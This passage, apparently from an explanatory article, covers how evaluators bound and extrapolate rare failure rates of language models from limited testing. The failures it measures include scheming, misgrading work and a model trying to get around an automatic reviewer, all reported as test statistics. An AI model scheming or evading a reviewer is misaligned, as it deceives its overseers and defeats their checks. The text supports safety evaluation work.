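| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 96 million | 47 million |

Published safety tests are often much smaller. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained not to scheme never misgraded work in 2,800 attempts, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900. They also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra tried to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples. Readers can calculate an upper bound from such a figure only if they know the number of samples.

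The bounds matter because people use these models so much. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will happen regularly after release. If a developer finds no failures in 100,000 tests, and people then have 100 million similar conversations a day, the test result is compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day.

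Extrapolation takes less testing than direct measurement. The evaluator makes the failure more common, for instance by partly reversing the training that suppressed it, then measures how the failure rate changes and projects the trend back to the released model. Evaluators can also draw samples from an altered model that fails often and weight each one to correct for the alteration, much as inverse-probability weighting corrects for unequal exposure. Other researchers have projected from a small set of test prompts to the much larger number a model will receive in use.

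Reichherzer and colleagues estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, using about 1,000 labelled attempts for each estimate. Their estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements in 37 of 41 cases. That is accurate enough to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not to rank two models whose rates differ by half. The method needs the probabilities that both versions of the model assign to every possible next word fragment, which outsiders can't usually get for commercial models. It also assumes that the trend continues beyond the measured range. And the evaluator has to specify the failure in advance, so extrapolation won't reveal new problems.
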